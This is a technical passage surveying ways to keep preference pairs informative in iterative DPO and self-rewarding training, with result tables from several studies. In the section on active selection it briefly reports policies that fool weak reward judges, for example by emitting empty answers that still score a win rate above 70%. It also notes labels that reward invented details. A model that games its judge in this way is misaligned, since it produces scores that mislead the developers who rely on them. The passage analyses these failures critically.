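| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 | 19.92 |
| Old rejected answers only | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 | 25.73 |
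| Full method | 19.07 | 29.44 | – | – | 27.94 |

Old rejected answers account for most of the final improvement. The provisional model mainly helps the policy reach it in two rounds instead of four, but each of those two rounds trains the model twice, so both methods take four training runs. With seven answers per model, the full method also generates 210,000 answers over its two rounds, compared with 140,000 over four ordinary rounds.

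In the first round, the current policy is the starting model, so the version with old rejected answers differs from ordinary self-rewarding only in having more candidates to reject. It did just 0.6 points better. By the third round, when the current policy had moved away from the starting model, the advantage had grown to about 10 points. Extra samples alone therefore probably don't explain the advantage, though these appear to be single runs.

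The benefit varied between models. Qwen2.5 7B had a length-controlled win rate of 34.01%, compared with 21.53% with ordinary self-rewarding. The difference for Llama 3.1 70B was 3 points on the length-controlled win rate and less than 1 point on the raw win rate. Mistral 7B improved on AlpacaEval 2 but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench than it did with ordinary self-rewarding.

Both methods improved with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, and Temporal Self-Rewarding stayed ahead, so wider contrasts seem to help even when the grading is better. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that rejected answers mainly need to differ enough from good chosen ones, though they also found the policy's own rejected answers especially useful. Rejecting old answers that have become very unlikely also risks squeezing. A developer who uses old answers should therefore check that the policy's own answers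 remain varied. Keeping some fresh rejected answers in each round is a reasonable precaution.

### Sampling more, or at a higher temperature

Drawing more samples keeps both answers newly generated, but the number needed grows quickly. If scores follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation halves, it takes about 60 samples to match the gap that five samples used to give between the best and worst answers. If the standard deviation halves again, it takes more than 300,000.

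Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats the scores as accurate. In the earlier example, real quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1, so about 92% of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average is error. Drawing more samples would mostly find answers that the scorer overrates.

Raising the sampling temperature takes almost no extra compute and can make it more likely that a problem yields both right and wrong solutions. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each a choice between one right and one wrong token, and the policy gets each step right 99% of the time at a temperature of 1. About 10% of its solutions then fail. At 1.3, it gets each step right 97% of the time, and 25% of solutions fail. The chance of getting both a right and a wrong solution in eight attempts rises from 55% to 90%.

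Pang and colleagues raised the temperature for this reason in their last two rounds on GSM8K, and Tu and colleagues saw further gains after raising it. This has the same drawback as using old answers, but to a lesser degree. The policy makes the additional mistakes less often at its normal temperature, and very high temperatures produce errors that it would never otherwise make.

### Asking for good and bad answers

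A developer can also ask the policy for a worse answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Just Say What You Want* because a small model had proved a poor judge. When Mistral 7B graded its own answers on a five-point scale, it gave about 80% of them a 4.

Their method makes each pair by adding two different instructions to the same prompt. One asks for an answer that deserves 10 out of 10, which becomes the chosen answer, and the other asks for an answer worth 3 out of 10, which becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains on the original prompt without either instruction. Each pair requires generating two answers and no scoring, but the researchers had to remove outputs containing phrases such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer".

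Developers can also use the requested score to control pair difficulty. Xu and colleagues raised the rejected answer's target score from 3 in the first round to 5 in the second and 7 in the third. They reasoned that a policy learns little from obvious contrasts once it has mastered them. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Mistral 7B in percent.

| Rejected answer's target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
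|---|---|---|---|
| 3 throughout | 23.4 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| 3, then 5, then 7 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 25.9 |

The difference after three rounds is 2.2 points, and each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The raw win rates differ somewhat more, at 24.9% and 21.4%. The researchers also cut the learning rate sharply in later rounds, to $10^{-8}$ in the third. It is surprising that changing the pairs made much difference at such a low rate, so the result needs repeating.

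An independent reward model rated answers higher, on average, when the requested score was higher. But nobody checks which answer in each pair is better, so the accuracy of the labels depends on how well the policy follows the instruction.

The method can't keep the gap wide indefinitely either. To explain why it works, Xu and colleagues assume that asking for a score $r$ reweights the policy's answers according to how close their quality $f$ is to $r$:

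$$\pi(y\mid x,r)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\gamma\,(f(x,y)-r)^2}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ measures how closely the policy follows the request. If the quality of its ordinary answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, asking for scores of 10 and $r$ gives an average gap of

$$(10-r)\,\frac{2\gamma s^2}{1+2\gamma s^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ and $r=3$, the gap is 3.5 points when $s=1$ and 1.4 when $s=0.5$. If the policy has lost variety, asking it for bad answers can only bring back the ones it still has. A model may do better in practice, because an instruction can prompt behaviour that is very rare without one.

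### Adding noise to the reference model

*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) changes how DPO measures the margin between answers and leaves the answers themselves unchanged. It starts from SPIN, an iterative method that always labels a human answer as preferred over the policy's own. In their experiments, SPIN stopped improving after its first round, and the probabilities of the policy's answers barely changed from one round to the next.

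One method adds random noise to the reference model's token scores for the rejected answer. The noise averages zero, but it lowers the answer's log-probability on average, because normalizing the probabilities to add up to 1 makes log-probability a concave function of the scores. A lower reference log-probability for the rejected answer reduces $z$, which increases the pair's weight through the factor $\sigma(-z)$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reduction of 10 nats at the start of a round takes $z$ from 0 to −1 and $\sigma(-z)$ from 0.5 to 0.73.

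A small added layer, which needs little extra computation, sets the amount of noise for each token. The layer is trained to make the two answers in a pair harder for the policy to separate, while the policy is trained to separate them. A penalty keeps the noise from growing too large.

The noise doesn't make the two answers more different, so it can't restore a contrast the pair lacks. At the start of a round, it can at most double the pair's weight, from 0.5 to 1. Yang and colleagues say the weight needs raising because the human and model answers already differ greatly in log-probability. But their reference model resets each round, so $z$ starts at 0 however large that difference is. If the noise helps, it may be because it keeps pairs active for longer within a round or makes training less regular.

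The full method kept improving for longer than SPIN. Zephyr 7B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.7% to 61.2% over the rounds, while SPIN ended near 58.6%. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 51.4% to 52.8%, compared with 51.7% for SPIN. Part of the gain came from relabelling the pairs, a second change in which GPT-4o-mini compared each human answer with the policy's and chose the better one. It rated about 30% of the policy's answers as at least equal to the human ones. Each change helped when tested on its own. The noise contributed most in the first round after SPIN, and the relabelling contributed most in the second.

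Some of those labels look questionable. When a prompt asked for a review of a recently bought item of clothing, the human answer said it couldn't buy clothes, while the policy invented a blouse and praised its fit. The researchers present the policy's answer as the better one. In another example, the trained model invented dimensions for a wine box that the prompt hadn't described, while the answer from SPIN's model said it didn't have the details. If a model began making things up more often, score gains on ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal it.

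Each pair in this experiment contains a human answer, so the result is less relevant to a loop in which the policy generates both answers.

### Moving to harder prompts

Harder prompts can restore the contrast between fresh answers. If the policy solves a problem 99% of the time, eight samples have only an 8% chance of including both a right and a wrong answer. If it solves the problem 70% of the time, the chance is 94%. The wrong answers are then mistakes the policy itself makes, so the developer gets contrast without giving up relevance.

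In *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), Ziyu Ye and colleagues set up a game between two roles, a creator and a solver. The creator picks prompts on which the policy's best and worst answers get very different scores, and writes variations of them. The solver answers the new prompts and trains on the resulting pairs. The prompts can therefore change as the policy improves.

It is hard to find a scorer that stays reliable as the prompts get harder. A program can generate larger arithmetic problems or logic puzzles together with their solutions, but a new research question or essay prompt has no answer key. A prompt may also produce a wide score gap because the scorer is unreliable on it, in which case selecting prompts by that gap would favor the ones the scorer misjudges.

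Harder prompts don't always help, even with a reliable scorer. In Qi and colleagues' islander experiments, switching to larger puzzles for the second round made almost no difference to accuracy. The model was still failing many small puzzles at that stage, so those puzzles could still supply useful pairs. New prompts should matter more once the old ones are nearly solved.

### Treating each pair differently in the loss

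If the answers can't change, the loss can still be adjusted to widen the log-probability gap more for some pairs than for others, for example by varying $\beta$. β-DPO, an earlier method, uses a lower $\beta$ for batches with small implicit margins. A lower $\beta$ makes the gradient smaller at first, because the gradient is scaled by $\beta$, but the gradient also shrinks more slowly as the gap widens. At $\beta=0.05$ it starts at half the size it has at $\beta=0.1$, and becomes the larger of the two once the gap has widened by about 18 nats.

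Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that one value per batch treats its easy and hard pairs alike, and that the formula can even make $\beta$ negative. His alternative sets a target for each pair. A reward model trained on the same preferences estimates the score gap $h$, and the loss then aims for an implicit margin of

$$z^*=c(|h|)\,h,$$

where $c$ is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. If $h=0.5$ and $c=4$, the target is 2. The policy should then treat the better answer as 88% likely to win, although the reward model's own estimate is 62%.

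Rho tested this on summaries with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and human preference labels. A language model judged each of 1,000 comparisons twice, with the order of the summaries swapped. Plain DPO had a net win rate (the share of wins minus the share of losses) of 42% to 45% against the starting model, depending on the sampling temperature. Amplifying only the small gaps raised this to 80% to 83%, while damping only the large ones gave 48% to 52%. The full method also beat β-DPO by 2 to 11 points.

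That is strong evidence for giving close pairs more attention in this setting, but the gain may not carry over to a self-generated loop. The method changes the target by changing each pair's weight:

$$w=\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}.$$

With $h=0.5$ and $c=4$, a pair whose human label agrees with the reward model gets a weight of 1.42. If the label disagrees, $h$ is −0.5 and the weight is 0.32. Much of the benefit could therefore come from giving less weight to doubtful human labels. In a loop where the same reward model orders every pair, no label disagrees with it, so all the weights lie between 0.5 and 2, and the closest pairs have weights near 1.

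Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found that emphasising weak preferences can do harm. Their labels say which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. Training then pushes the stronger pair's implicit margin $z_s$ above that of the weaker pair, $z_w$:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(z_s-\mathrm{clip}(z_w)\big).$$

The clipping limits $z_w$ to a fixed range, and no gradient passes through $z_w$, so each comparison trains the policy only on the stronger pair. If the comparisons are random, the policy trains nine times as often on a pair stronger than 90% of the others as on one stronger than only 10%. A second version of the method uses every pair equally often, which gives weak preferences a larger share of the training.

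The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, averaged over six random seeds. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the preferred response.

| Training | Accuracy | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 11.7% |
| Score gap used as a weight | 72.1% | 11.0% |
| Score gap used as a margin | 71.9% | 12.4% |
| Comparisons, every pair used equally | 80.0% | 12.3% |
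| Comparisons, strong pairs used more | 71.1% | 14.2% |

Using every pair equally made the policy much better at ranking answers, but not at writing them. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the policy fitted noisy weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. Its ranking accuracy didn't fall when they replaced the comparison labels with random ones, so the gain in ranking probably came from how often each pair appeared. Weighting each pair by its score gap didn't help, so emphasis on strong pairs can't fully explain the better answers.

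The best version took 1.24 times as long to train as DPO for the same number of steps. It also did best with 5,000 pairs and comparisons labelled by GPT-4.1, with a win rate of 11.1% compared with 7.7% for plain DPO.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rho boosted close pairs while using a reward model to discount suspect labels, whereas Chittepu and colleagues gave weak pairs a larger role without correcting their labels. Close pairs may be useful only when their labels are reliable. Both studies used a single round on existing answers, so neither shows how a per-pair loss behaves as a policy's own answers converge.

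### When random pairs do just as well

Active learning is a more general approach that estimates which pairs will be most informative and labels those. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random selection in online DPO. Both versions used the same number of labels and updates, and both drew new answers from the current policy throughout. The active version first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write. From the pairs for those prompts, it then chose the ones with the largest implicit margins in either direction and sent them to a judge for labelling.

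The table shows selected results, averaged over three seeds. The win rate is against the model before DPO, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns show the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points. Beaver, Skywork and DeBERTa are reward models, and DeBERTa is the weakest of the three.

| Policy, task and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
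|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions, GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2B, instructions, Skywork | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |
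| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

With the GPT-5 judges, random selection gave a higher win rate than active selection in every setting. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of sampling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

Active selection's clearest benefit was preventing collapse when Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness. The large average losses under random selection came with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, which suggests that some runs failed badly and others didn't. But active selection gave no such protection on general instructions with Skywork, and on Llama with DeBERTa it was the active version that collapsed. Three seeds are too few to say how often either method fails.

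The collapses also show that a win rate can be misleading. In one Gemma run with Beaver as the judge, the average answer length fell from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. After training with DeBERTa, a Llama model answered a question about naphthalene with a claim about an election.

Oh and colleagues report that policies trained with this weak judge often had win rates above 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The averages over seeds are less extreme. Qwen3 1.7B reached a 97.9% win rate on harmlessness with random pairs and lost 5.3 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B had a win rate of 73.7% and lost 11.5 points. Developers need a separate test of general ability to catch such failures, whatever method they use to select pairs.

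This experiment gives reason for caution about elaborate selection, but it doesn't test whether hard pairs help. A large implicit margin means the policy already separates the two answers clearly. For a margin of size 2, the factor $\sigma(-z)$ is 0.12 if the judge agrees with the policy ($z=2$) and 0.88 if it disagrees ($z=-2$). The active version therefore used much of its budget on pairs from which the policy had little left to learn, and some on pairs where the policy or the judge was badly wrong.

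The heavy computation is also specific to this kind of selection. A loop that already scores several answers per prompt can select pairs by score gap with almost no extra computation.

### Selecting once or every round

Jin and colleagues tested whether repeated selection is worth the trouble. They trained Llama 2 7B to imitate individual users' writing, such as product reviews and research abstracts. The policy wrote ten answers per prompt, and the scorer was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with what the user actually wrote. Their method, GAP-DPO, picks the pair with the largest value of

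$$\sigma(-\hat z)\,(q_w-q_l),$$

where $\hat z$ is an estimate of the implicit margin. This is the earlier formula for the gain without the similarity factor.

Choosing pairs by the score gap alone did nearly as well. Including the implicit margin raised ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, by 0.04 to 0.3 points on three tasks and by 1.3 points on news headlines. Both versions clearly beat methods that selected pairs by implicit reward, but those methods chose pairs without access to ROUGE, the metric used in the final test.

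The researchers then compared training on one fixed set of pairs with generating and selecting new answers after every pass over the data. Reselection gave no clear advantage on either task they tested. They add that repeated selection can make training unstable, and recommend selecting once and training for several passes.

This appears to contradict the evidence that fresh samples help. A likely explanation is that the policy changed little. Jin and colleagues used $\beta=1$, ten times the usual value, which keeps the policy close to its reference, so its original answers would have stayed fairly representative. The tasks also had a fixed human text to imitate, and each had only about 1,700 to 3,600 prompts. Selecting once is sensible under those conditions and avoids most of the sampling. It is less likely to work when a low $\beta$ or several reference resets let the policy change substantially.

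### How to isolate the effect of difficulty

Most of these remedies change several things at once. Temporal Self-Rewarding changes the age and quality of the answers as well as the gap between them, and it generates more samples. The noise experiment also changed the labels. The score-gap experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues had better controls, but each covered only one round.

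Of these, the experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the schedule. Both versions used the same prompts, made one pair from each, and kept the request for the chosen answer the same throughout. But no version fixed the rejected answer's target at 5 or 7, so the experiment can't rule out that closer pairs work better throughout and the schedule itself adds nothing. Asking for a bad answer may change its style or length as well as its quality.

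A cleaner comparison would begin each round from a shared checkpoint. The policy would write a large pool of answers, and every version would use the same prompts, chosen answers, number of pairs and number of updates. Only the rejected answers would differ:

| Version | Rejected answer | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Slightly worse than the chosen one | Current policy |
| Wide | Much worse | Current policy |
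| Old | As bad as in the wide version | Starting model |

The researchers would run each version twice, once with correct labels and once with an ordinary scorer's labels. With correct labels, comparing close with wide pairs would measure the effect of difficulty, and comparing wide with old pairs would measure the value of freshness. Comparing the two kinds of label on close pairs would measure the harm from ranking answers in the wrong order. The researchers could use a stronger reward model, kept separate from the ordinary scorer, to simulate real quality, and could match the rejected answers for length.

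Testing a schedule would take four more runs over several rounds, one that keeps the gap wide, one that keeps it narrow, one that gradually narrows it and one that widens it. If narrowing beat the other three, the order of difficulty would matter. If widening did as well as narrowing, the benefit would more likely come from varying the gap.

Such a study would also need about 3,700 test prompts, instead of the usual 805 from AlpacaEval, to reduce the sampling error on the difference between two win rates near 25% to 1 point. It would need several training seeds for each version as well.
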